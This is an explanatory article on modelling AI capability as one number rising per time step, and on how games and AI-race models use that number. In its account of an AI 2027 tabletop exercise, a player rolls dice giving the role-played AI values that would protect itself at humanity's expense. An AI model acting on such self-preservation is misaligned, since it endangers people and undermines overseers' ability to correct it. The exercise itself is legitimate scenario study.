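# Modelling AI capability as a single number that rises each time step, and what this hides from forecasters

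## What does it mean to model AI capability as one number that rises each time step?

Many models of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) represent how capable AI is with one number. Designers of policy games use such models, as do economists who study races between AI developers and forecasters who want to know in which year a given ability will arrive. The number begins at some starting value and rises every turn, month or year, and it rises faster when someone puts more into research. When it reaches a chosen value, it triggers an event, such as AI taking over programming or the game ending. The arithmetic is much the same in games and forecasts, and it is short enough to do by hand.

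### The rule and its parts

The number is the capability index, C for short. The model updates it once per time step, which is a fixed period such as a year. The amount that C gains in one ordinary step is the increment, g. A further number, the investment modifier m, scales the increment up or down according to how much money, staff or computing power goes into research; at m = 1, research runs at its usual level. Put together:

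C(next) = C(now) + g × m

A milestone is a value of C at which something happens in the model. The modeller chooses the scale of C and where on it to put the milestone, which the rule doesn't determine.

An invented model with round numbers makes this concrete. C starts at 0, the time step is one year, g is 10 and the milestone is at 100. With m = 1 the index goes 10, 20, 30 and so on, and reaches the milestone in year 10. With m = 2 it gains 20 a year and gets there in year 5. With m at one half, the wait is 20 years. In general:

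years to milestone = (milestone − starting value) ÷ (g × m)

The date depends on nothing else. If the milestone moves from 100 to 120, the index reaches it in year 12. With the milestone at 100, lowering g from 10 to 8 lengthens the wait by two and a half years, while raising g to 12 shortens it by only about one and two thirds, so equal errors in g in opposite directions shift the date by different amounts. The modifier m can also change along the way. If spending stays normal for five years and m then doubles, the index rises from 50 at 20 a year and reaches 100 after seven and a half years in total.

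The quantity m need not be money. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who can follow safety procedures or skip them, and who must complete a set number of development steps to reach the goal. Safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at some speed above 1. This speed plays the same role as m. An unsafe developer moving at speed 2 needs half as many rounds as a safe one.

### Adding an amount or multiplying by a factor

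The rule adds to capability at each time step, whereas many quantities in technology grow by multiplication. The difference considerably affects what an observer sees before the milestone arrives.

A second index grows by multiplication, so it can't start at zero and starts at 1 instead. If it grows by a factor of about 1.58 each year, it also reaches the milestone of 100 in year 10. After five years, the adding index is at 50 and the multiplying index is at 10. The multiplying index rises from 63 to 100 in its final year. Someone who saw only the first half of each run would probably guess very different dates for the two milestones, even though they fall in the same year.

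The effect of doubling investment is also less clear when the index grows by a constant factor, as the second index does, at about 58% a year. If doubling investment means "twice the progress", that could mean applying the yearly growth factor twice in a year, which brings the milestone forward to year 5, or doubling the percentage to about 117% a year, which brings it forward to just under six years.

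The adding rule and the multiplying rule can describe the same growth, because a logarithm counts multiplications. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, since three doublings lead from 1 to 8. If an underlying quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and C gains 10 points with each doubling, then C rises by 10 a year, as in the invented model, while the quantity grows to 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 when C reaches 100. Fixed increments in a logarithm are exponential growth in the original quantity. To interpret a chart on which capability rises in a straight line, a reader therefore needs to know whether the axis shows the quantity itself or its logarithm.

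Technology forecasters have long used the logarithmic version. The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied a generalised form of Moore's law to the costs of 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of this year's cost equals the logarithm of last year's cost, plus a constant called the drift, plus noise. The drift is the same quantity as g × m, with a minus sign when costs fall. Solar modules have dropped in cost by about 10% a year since 1980, and a 10% drop subtracts about 0.105 from the natural logarithm whether the module costs $50 or $1.

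### Steps or a smooth flow, certain or random

A game has to model time in steps because players take turns. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an AI role-play in which each turn stood for one or two years. Steps this long affect the result. If m is 3 in the invented model, the formula puts the milestone at three years and four months. With yearly steps, the index is 90 after year 3 and 120 after year 4, so the model doesn't register the milestone until the end of year 4, when the index is 20 above it. Monthly steps would put the milestone at exactly month 40.

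As the steps shrink further, the model approaches continuous time, in which C changes at the rate g × m at every instant and its level is the running total of all past rates (in calculus, their integral). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a very simple version, in which two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing at full speed), and each firm's capability is the integral of its past speeds. Gan (2026) also uses continuous time in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which studies what a pact between rival powers to pause AI development would need. Gan's index runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Its pace varies with computing power and with the index itself. When the increment is steady, though, the choice between discrete steps and continuous time is mostly a matter of convenience.

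Randomness makes a bigger difference. If a coin flip decides each year's gain in the invented model, with 15 points for heads and 5 for tails, the average gain is still 10, but the milestone no longer has a single date. About 14% of runs reach it by year 8, 62% by year 10 and 93% by year 12, and a run of all tails would take until year 20. Avin and colleagues used dice to tie luck to investment. A team rolled one die for every unit of research "talent" it committed to a project, so more talent gave it more chances but no guarantee of success.

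Chance can enter the model in two ways, which give different results over long periods. In the coin version, a lucky year raises the index permanently because each step starts from where the last one ended. The spread of outcomes (measured as a standard deviation) therefore grows from 5 points after one year to about 16 after ten. The other version adds noise around a fixed line, so a lucky year doesn't affect later years and the spread is still 5 points in year 10. Farmer and Lafond chose the first kind, a random walk with drift, and report that it forecast costs more accurately on average than fitting a line, especially over short periods. Its errors also grow the further ahead it forecasts, as one would expect, even when the forecaster knows the drift perfectly.

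### Why modellers accept so simple a rule

The rule leaves out nearly everything that happens in a research laboratory. Modellers accept this for practical reasons, and the main reason depends on what they are building.

Simple models suit games, theory and data analysis for different reasons. Players in a game may have only an afternoon, and they have to see at a glance what another unit of investment will get them. Theorists want equations they can solve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how well tests pick up dangerous abilities in AI systems. Its model can be solved with formulas alone, which the paper presents as an advantage because other researchers can place it inside a model of an AI race without making the whole harder to compute. People working from data want few unknowns. Farmer and Lafond need only a drift and a noise level for each technology,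 which helps because many of their records have only 15 or 20 data points.

One number per actor also puts actors in order and gives the distance between them. Armstrong and colleagues used it this way in a 2016 race model that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. Each firm has one capability number, and when every firm knows all the numbers, the gap between the first and the second determines how much safety the winner will choose. (The number there doesn't rise at all. It stands for how quickly a firm could develop the technology, so it is closer to g × m than to C.)

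Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, defends modelling more generally, arguing that anyone who makes a projection is already using an implicit model, with its assumptions hidden. A person who says that AI will do most office work in ten years "at this rate" has assumed a starting point, a rate and a milestone, even if they haven't written them down. Once they do, someone else can change one of them and see how the ten-year estimate changes.

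### Teaching, exploring strategy and predicting dates

How much the simplification matters depends on what the model is for. A teaching model can be wrong about the pace of AI and still serve its purpose. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that they set progress in Intelligence Rising, the game that grew out of the earlier role-play, faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than the players had expected. The faster pace also kept the world's politics familiar for the length of a game. They later judged that this pace had been closer to real events than they had intended. That is the designers' own impression, and choosing a pace for its effect on players is not a forecasting method, even if the pace turns out to be about right.

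Exploring strategy requires more of a model, but not necessarily accurate values. Strategists want to know what happens if one side spends more, pauses or cheats, and the answers are usually comparisons. In the invented model, doubling m halves the wait whether g is 10, 5 or 2, so a strategist can rely on that result within the model without knowing g. Gan reports that, in one worked example, an agreement to pause remains supportable through month 18.9, and through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan says the baseline numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the useful part is the direction, and perhaps the rough size, of the change.

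A forecaster who predicts a date loses this protection. If g is really 5 and not 10, the milestone moves from year 10 to year 20, and the model gives no way to tell which value is right. The forecaster needs a measurable index, its present value, an increment that past data support and that will persist, a modifier tied to actual spending, and a milestone on the same scale that matches the ability in question. A teacher needs none of these and a strategist needs only a few, but an error in any of them affects the forecaster's date.

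A model's usefulness in teaching or in arguments about strategy does not show that it can forecast. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when and where they will strike. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) warns against confusing exploratory, explanatory and predictive models, and uses the Fragile Families Challenge to show how hard prediction can be. The challenge asked 160 teams to predict children's life outcomes from a common dataset, and their models, built in widely different ways, only narrowly beat a simple baseline. AI capability may well be more predictable than a child's life, but it is still very easy to add calendar years to the time axis of a model whose author did not intend them.

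### What the rule assumes

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to think about where AI is going, gives non-linearity, feedback and possible discontinuity as the reasons why extrapolating from past trends is difficult. The update rule, in its basic form with a certain increment, assumes all of these away, and a few other things besides:

- Units are equal. The step from 10 to 20 is as large a gain in capability as the step from 80 to 90.
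- The rate is steady. At the same level of investment, year 9 brings exactly what year 1 brought.
- Returns to investment are proportional. If m simply follows spending, twice the money gives twice the progress and ten times the money gives ten times, with no point at which a further dollar achieves less than the one before.
- There is no feedback from C to g. AI at 90 gives its builders no more help in reaching 100 than AI at 10 gave them in reaching 20.
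- Nothing jumps. With m at 1 the index cannot go from 40 to 80 in a year, whatever anyone discovers.
- Ability is of one kind. A system at 60 is simply ahead of a system at 50, and the model has no way to express that the second might be the better programmer and the worse chemist.

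## How do games about AI move capability forward?

Games about AI rarely use the update rule unchanged. If every team gained ten points a turn whatever it did, players would have nothing to decide, so designers let them buy progress, gamble on it, steal it or hold it back. Four games do this in different ways. One is a modification of the computer game Civilization V. In Intelligence Rising and an exercise from the AI Futures Project, people play governments and AI companies. The fourth is a 2026 simulation in which language models play the companies.

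### Research points and a shared risk counter

In 2018 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge released a modification of Civilization V, a game in which each player builds a civilisation from its first city to the space age. The modification adds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Shai Shapira developed it, and Shahar Avin, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, managed the project. Avin says in CSER's announcement that the aim is to let players experience the tensions and hard decisions on the way to superintelligence.

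The capability index here is a stock of AI research points. Players put resources into buildings, some of which produce research points, and the first civilisation to collect enough points wins. A player with more research buildings gains points faster, so these buildings serve as the investment modifier.

A second counter, shared by all players, measures risk. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, every research centre on the map raises it, whoever owns the centre. When it reaches 800, everyone loses to an AI that nobody controls. Safety centres slow the rise, but players can research AI long before they have the technology to start making it safe. Military AI gives an advantage in war and adds to the risk.

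An example with invented yields shows how the two counters interact. Suppose each research centre gives its owner 1 research point a turn and adds 1 point of risk, and a civilisation needs 400 research points to win. A civilisation with four centres and no rivals wins on turn 100, when risk is at 400. If three rivals also have four centres each, risk rises by 16 a turn and reaches 800 on turn 50. The game then ends for everyone, with each player on only 200 research points. With enough safety centres to halve the rise in risk, both counters would fill on turn 100. Each player's research counter climbs as steadily as in the invented model of the previous section, but the end date depends on what all the players build.

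The reviewer never felt this pressure. On the "prince" difficulty setting, they were so far ahead of the other civilisations that they could wait for safety centres. They also object that the game shows players exactly when the AI will take over, when much of the danger comes from nobody knowing, but they concede that a long game that could end at an unknowable point wouldn't be much fun. A designer therefore has a good reason to show the milestone on the screen, even though a forecaster has to estimate where it is.

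### Levels, talent and dice

Intelligence Rising measures AI capability in levels of technology. In the early version that Avin and colleagues describe, players worked through a tree of technologies in which each one unlocked later ones. The designers later simplified the tree, which according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues now has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. There are four levels. At level 4, research can produce either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI systems that each perform particular tasks. The levels only show the order of the technologies, so the gap between levels 1 and 2 needn't be the same size as the gap between levels 3 and 4.

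A turn takes about half an hour to play. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page says each turn represents two years and exercises frequently span ten to fourteen. This fits the election rule in the later version, where the American government faces a vote every second turn, or every four years. In each turn a team chooses two actions, such as hacking a rival or proposing a law, and assigns all its AI "talent" to research projects. Talent is a single modifier that represents investment in researchers, data and compute.

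Dice decide whether the research works, with one die for each unit of talent in the early version. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players of a later version, has the game master roll several six-sided dice to resolve actions, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success. If research uses the same rule, each die fails with probability 2/3, and n dice all fail with probability (2/3)^n. If one success is enough to complete a project, the chance of completing it is therefore 1 − (2/3)^n. The value of extra talent changes a good deal if a project needs two successes, or if every success counts separately:

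| Dice rolled | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two successes | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 56% | 11% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 87% | 54% | 1.67 |
| 6 | 91% | 65% | 2.00 |

When one success is enough, the second die adds 22 percentage points and the sixth adds about 4, so returns diminish from the start. When a project needs two successes, a single die is useless, and the third and fourth dice add the most, about 15 points each. Returns are proportional to the number of dice only if each success counts as a separate piece of progress. A designer can therefore build a theory of research investment into a game, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing how to read the dice.

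The one-success rule also limits speed. Suppose a success moves a team up one level, and it can climb only one level a turn. The average wait for a level is three turns, or six years, with one die, 1.8 turns with two dice, and about 1.1 with six. The wait can't fall below one turn however much talent a team has, so four levels take at least eight years. In the invented model, by contrast, ten times the investment always gives ten times the speed. Under the one-success rule, teams also gain by spreading talent out. A team that puts six dice on one project has a 91% chance of completing it, while a team that splits them evenly between two projects completes 1.4 on average.

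The game lets capability feed back into investment, which the basic update rule does not. One card in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the first-level technology "General Language Model", gives the team that develops it one more unit of talent. A team that succeeded with two dice can then roll three for its next project, which raises its chance of success from 56% to 70% under the one-success rule. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams playing technology companies favour projects that increase their research capacity.

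Teams can also advance without doing the research. Published breakthroughs help everyone, and more than one team often reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn. Theft of AI systems or the methods behind them was among the most common events in the 43 games the facilitators reviewed. A successful thief jumps to the victim's level in one turn, which no ordinary increment would allow. Investment can also fall. When China blockades Taiwan and cuts off its chip exports, American companies' research slows but doesn't stop. Compute became so contentious that the designers added a separate mechanism for it after a participant asked for one.

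A team wins by safely developing AGI or comprehensive AI services, or by holding a three-point lead for a full turn in budget or in military, cyber or "soft" power. Everyone loses if a team develops one of the two final technologies without enough safety work, or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and tends to drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, which puts all players under time pressure, much like the risk counter in the Civilization modification. Even after a team reaches the capability milestone, a dice roll typically decides whether the system is safe.

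### Capability on a timetable

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise that starts from its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI systems that speed up AI research lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon when about a dozen people played roles such as the American president, and he played the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training stronger AI.

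AI abilities in this game rise at the pace in *AI 2027*, so players don't roll for them. Adler instead rolled dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that would protect itself at humanity's expense if it had to choose. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, luck affects when a capability arrives.

A timetable replaces both the increment and the investment modifier. In the invented model, the facilitator would read out the next value from a list, say 10, 25, 50 and 100, at the end of each round. The gaps between values can widen to represent accelerating progress, and the facilitator needs no formula. The list is only a default, which events in the game can override. In one version of the exercise, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI, and in another session, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute.

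The rules for turning such events into a new level of capability do not seem to be public. In the comments on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a game designer's 2026 post, one reader asks to see the rules of the exercise. Another, who had played an AI Futures wargame that lasted more than six hours, wanted to trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies but felt that it depended on a game master's hurried decisions. Human players also limit the exercise. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so the AI's official capability can rise without its player becoming any more capable.

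The post responds to a different game, *The Endgame*, which had about 40 players, three rounds and no resources to spend. A team playing OpenAI could release a new model just by declaring it. The post argues that this left too much open for a useful simulation, and proposes that teams spend fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital on their actions. AI research would have diminishing returns, but AI itself would snowball until it was almost unstoppable at around "Tier 6". The AI's true capability would also be private, unlike the risk counter in the Civilization modification.

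The AI Futures exercise takes its pace from a forecast, so it can't provide evidence for that forecast. Even a hundred sessions in which superhuman AI appeared in 2027 would only show what players do on that timetable.

### Compute in place of capability

In the simulation from 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each play the company that made them. Each turn is a year. At the start of a turn, US and Chinese computing power each grow by a set amount, which represents new power supply and data centres. Their combined total can't exceed 5,000 units, and only half of the US share and four fifths of the Chinese share can go to AI.

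Each company then takes up to two of seven actions. It can buy compute from its country's pool, speed up construction, invest its capital for a 10% return, or try to influence its government, its rivals or the public. Three language models check whether each plan follows the rules. If the companies' combined compute orders exceed the available supply, the simulation scales them down.

Nothing in this design records how capable a company's AI is. Compute comes closest, and it follows the familiar rule with a ceiling:

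compute(next) = compute(now) + yearly build-out, up to the cap

If the two countries start with 2,000 units between them and add 500 a year, they reach the cap after six turns. The designers ran dozens of tests, but each lasted three turns, so the cap would not have mattered with starting figures like these.

Two kinds of feedback make the line steeper over time. The action that speeds up construction raises the yearly build-out, so every later increment is larger. If the build-out starts at 500 units a year and companies raise it by 50 each year, they build 7,250 units in ten years instead of 5,000, ignoring the cap. Companies also earn capital in proportion to their influence multiplied by their compute, and they can spend that capital on more compute.

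Using compute as the measure leaves out gains from better algorithms, so a company that trains a much better model on the same chips makes no progress in the simulation. Old chips also stay as useful as new ones; the designers list depreciation and differences between chip generations among the things to add. The real abilities of the language models playing and refereeing the game also affect the results. Newer versions played the same companies better than older ones did, and early referees, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce the resource limits. Switching to newer models fixed that problem.

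The simulation ends after a set number of years, whatever level of capability has been reached, and then compares the companies' scores. Each score combines a formula with other language models' judgement of how well the company behaved. A company wins outright if its score is at least twice the runner-up's, which didn't happen in any test. When the designers gave the formula more weight, companies concentrated on acquiring compute and capital. So the designers influence how fast a company's compute rises through the scoring rule as well as through the build-out rate they set.

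### Did Intelligence Rising get the pace right?

The designers of Intelligence Rising later judged that their sped-up pace had been more accurate than their own median estimates. They had expected the technology tree they drew up in 2019 and 2020 to give a fairly accurate path over the following decades, but the accuracy of the pace surprised them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on questions about benchmarks and compute that came due in 2024 or 2025. This gives some support to the designers' judgment that their medians were too slow.

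The 43 games used much the same core rules, so they don't count as 43 separate tests of the pace. Players could change how quickly a team moved through the levels, but their play couldn't show whether the levels matched the outside world. The evidence is a single comparison between one technology tree and about four years of history. At two years a turn, that covers roughly two turns of a game that lasts four to six, and it hardly tests the upper levels, where AGI appears.

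It is also hard to define what a wrong forecast would have been. "General Language Model" could describe systems of very different strength, and the dice make a level arrive at different times in different games, so the game made no single dated prediction that someone could later mark right or wrong. If a fast pace fits better than a slower median, the median was too slow, but an even faster pace might have fitted better.

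The three facilitators who made the judgement were not independent. As they acknowledge, they had helped design the game, ran the sessions, supplied the reflections and co-wrote the paper. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led a structured session to collect their views. The facilitators had also filled in record forms for 17 of the 43 games. These steps probably helped them remember what happened in the games, but could do little to reduce any bias towards confirming their own design.

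The game's designers acknowledge that it gave the leading roles to large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and brought in outside startups only as sudden shocks, whereas small startups went on to develop many of the most innovative systems. They had chosen Microsoft mainly because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI, and they didn't foresee how large a part OpenAI itself would play. They expected new AI products to become hugely popular but didn't specifically anticipate ChatGPT. The missing startups may not matter much for an index that tracks only the frontier, since it rises regardless of which company makes the advance. They matter more in a game that gives each company its own index, because the game can get the overall pace about right while putting the wrong companies in the lead.

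## How do mathematical models of an AI race use the number?

Mathematical models of an AI race also give each company or country its own capability number, but no human players make the decisions. The modeller writes down what each developer wants and works out what it would then do. This usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Most of these models are used to study how much safety developers will give up to finish first. Some don't include time, while others include a date for every level of capability, so their conclusions depend to different degrees on how the number rises.

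### Capability as a fixed score

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race without time steps. It is the first version of the 2016 race model mentioned earlier. There are n teams, and each has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and pays for it in capability:

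score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team's safety is 0.7, the project succeeds with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If both are completely safe, they score 0.2 and −0.1, and the stronger team wins. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.3, and the stronger team can respond by cutting its own safety. When both know each other's capability, the cutting stops once the stronger team's safety equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, e, because the weaker team then has nothing to gain from further cuts. With a gap of 0.3 and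 e = 1, the stronger team wins with safety of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the winner's safety to 0.6.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two or more teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the risk is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

and it falls to zero once μ reaches e × n. If everyone knows everything, the risk is 1 − μ ÷ (e × (n + 1)) for μ up to e, with a longer formula beyond that. In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these risks:

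| Teams (n) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Risk falls as μ rises, because the advantage a team gains by cutting safety is then small compared with the differences in capability. Risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also makes the race more dangerous. Some of these results have exceptions even within the model. For example, when each team knows only its own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

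Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that the outcome could come from a dynamic process, but they leave it out. Their formulas still show what would happen if the two teams' capabilities grew for a while before the deciding moment. If both teams gained the same number of points, the gap between them would stay the same, and so would the winner's safety. If both doubled their capability, the gap would double too. With two teams that know each other's capability and e at 1, doubling μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. The same team would be ahead under either growth rule, but the risk would differ. The size of the gap matters because the model measures capability in units of safety, with one point equal to what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

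Later models change the assumptions about how a lead turns into a win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can only pause or race, and a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A lead in capability improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory, and a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Under the paper's formulas, when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A state would pause while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers that figure to 2.2.

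In this setting too, a smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier, and the temptation to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. But they qualify the result about information, finding that revealing capabilities can lower the risk as well as raise it, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

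Roussel and colleagues list the lack of a time dimension as a limitation of their model. They expect that in a race with several moves, pausing would make sense for a state only until further safety work benefited it less than getting ahead of its rival. A model in which capability never changes can't show when that point comes.

### Capability as completed steps

*To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, models capability as a count of completed steps, and teams that skip safety procedures move faster. If the goal is W steps away and a safe team completes one step per round, the safe team needs W rounds. An unsafe team that moves s times as fast needs W ÷ s. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, the unsafe team needs 66.7 rounds, so it finishes in round 67, when the safe team still has 33 steps left.

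The first team to finish wins a prize, B, and teams that finish together share it. Each round also brings in a smaller income, b, from AI products, and safe teams pay a cost, c, per round for their precautions. An unsafe team has a probability, p, of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. Each round, there is also a chance that someone discovers its behaviour, and then it earns nothing that round. Teams tend to copy the strategies of teams that earn more per round, so those strategies spread.

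In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Using the paper's prize of 10,000 and ignoring the smaller amounts, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 150 × (1 − p) | 75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe teams each expect 5,000, half the prize, over 100 rounds, or 50 a round. Two unsafe teams each expect the same amount in two thirds of the time, or 75 a round, if they avoid disaster. If p is the chance of disaster, everyone therefore does better when all teams are safe if 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.33. If unsafe teams move s times as fast as safe ones, the threshold is 1 − 1/s.

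Safe behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk of disaster, p, is much higher, because an unsafe team does so well against a safe one. *To regulate or not* tests for this by adding up each strategy's payoffs against both kinds of rival. Safe behaviour spreads if 50 + 0 is more than (150 + 75) × (1 − p), which means p must be above 0.78. In general, p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

Regulation that enforces safety therefore helps when p is between 0.33 and 0.78. In that range, the teams would all be better off if they were all safe, but they drift towards being unsafe. Above 0.78, they choose safety anyway. Below 0.33, enforcing safety lowers their average payoff, because they gain more from speed than they lose from the risk. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, since a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team that beats all the others.

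Han and colleagues call the developers' average payoff "social welfare", but it doesn't include harm to people outside the race. In the main version of the model, a disaster doesn't hurt the other teams either. When they let it hurt the rivals too, the thresholds for short races stay the same. A government that also counted harm to the public would probably want to enforce safety at much lower values of p than 0.33.

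In a very long race, the prize is so distant that income earned along the way matters more. The speed s then no longer affects whether a world of safe teams does better than a world of unsafe ones. With the paper's values of b = 4 and c = 1, and no monitoring, developers earn more on average by taking risks when p is below 0.5. Yet teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move can compete with unsafe teams whenever p is above 0.25. Between those values, developers take fewer risks than would maximise their average income, and the paper recommends encouraging them to take more. The advice for a short race at the same level of risk can be the opposite.

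The two thresholds for short races don't depend on all steps being equally hard. W cancels out of them, and s enters only as the ratio of the teams' finishing times. The thresholds would still be 0.33 and 0.78 if the last ten steps took as long as the first ninety, or if the teams sped up as they advanced, provided that the unsafe team got through every stage 1.5 times as fast as the safe team.

The thresholds change, though, if speed depends on the date. If computers improve so quickly that both teams' speeds double every 25 rounds, the safe team finishes in about 48 rounds and the unsafe team in about 38. The slower team does more of its work late in the race, with better computers, so its rival finishes only 1.27 times as fast. The thresholds drop to about 0.21 and 0.74. Without this doubling, an unsafe team that saved time only on the first half of the steps would need 83 rounds, which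 gives thresholds of 0.17 and 0.72. In both cases the three zones remain, but a risk of 0.25 now falls in the zone where regulation helps.

The lower threshold also depends on measuring payoffs per round. Over a whole race, two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe teams, but get it sooner. If developers cared only about their total payoff, they would be better off if every team were safe, given almost any chance of disaster.

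Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know only whether the race is short or long, not exactly when it will end. The answer depends on how W compares with B ÷ b, which is 2,500 steps with their values. An error of a factor of two hardly matters in a race of about 100 steps, but someone who can't tell whether the goal is 1,000 or 10,000 steps away doesn't know which advice to follow. W may also change. Han and colleagues suggest that discoveries of unsafe behaviour could lengthen the race, and that general AI may require results from several races with different timescales.

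### Capability with a changing speed

Speed can depend on both the level of capability and the date. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines the two in one equation, which Gan also uses to study pacts to pause AI. The index, F, is the same too. It starts at 0 with what *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, calls the "Automated Coder", and reaches 1 when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed at which F rises is

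dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here, dF/dt is the capability gained per month, K is the lab's total compute and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. The function φ(F) is research productivity, or how much a given amount of research achieves when AI is at level F. It rises with F because better AI helps with AI research. Gan sets the exponent ε, the research elasticity, to 1/2, so four times the research compute only doubles the rate of capability gain.

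For the calibration, Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that productivity rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, and that labs at full speed put half their compute into capability research. A scale factor in φ then makes the whole range take 18 months. Under these assumptions, the index and its speed develop as follows, next to an index that rises steadily over the same period:

| Month | F | Speed of F per month | Steady index |
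|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |

F reaches the halfway point at about month 15. The first quarter of the range takes 11 months and the last quarter takes one. An observer who drew a straight line through the first nine months would expect the whole range to take about 51 months.

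Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The 18 months comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which is a judgement. Gan assumes the compute growth, the tenfold rise in productivity and the value of ε. All of these affect the date. Crossing the range would take 81 months at the starting speed, with no growth in compute or productivity. Growth in compute alone would cut this to 30 months, and the rise in productivity alone would cut it to 32.

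Gan's equation also gives a shorter delay than the basic update rule when a lab does less research. Under the basic rule, halving the modifier doubles the wait, from 18 months to 36. In Gan's calibration, halving x from 50% to 25% delays arrival only to month 22.1. With an elasticity of 1/2, half the research compute still gives about 71% of the speed, which by itself would make the wait 25.5 months. The lab also does more of its research later, when it has more compute, which shortens that wait by about three months.

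The shape of φ plays no part in that delay. Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F) shows why. Getting from 0 to 1 then requires a fixed total of research effort, and the lab arrives when it has accumulated that much. Changing x affects how quickly it accumulates the effort but not how much it needs. In symbols, if γ is the growth rate of research capacity (which doubles every 12 months here), T is the arrival time at research share x, and exp is the exponential function, then

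exp(γT) = 1 + (0.5 ÷ x)^ε × (exp(18γ) − 1)

If productivity stayed constant and a new scale factor kept the full-speed period at 18 months, F would pass halfway after 11 months instead of 15. Halving research would still delay arrival to month 22.1. The shape of φ therefore strongly affects the dates of intermediate milestones, even when it doesn't affect the date of arrival. Because of the same cancellation, the thresholds in *To regulate or not* don't change when teams speed up as they advance.

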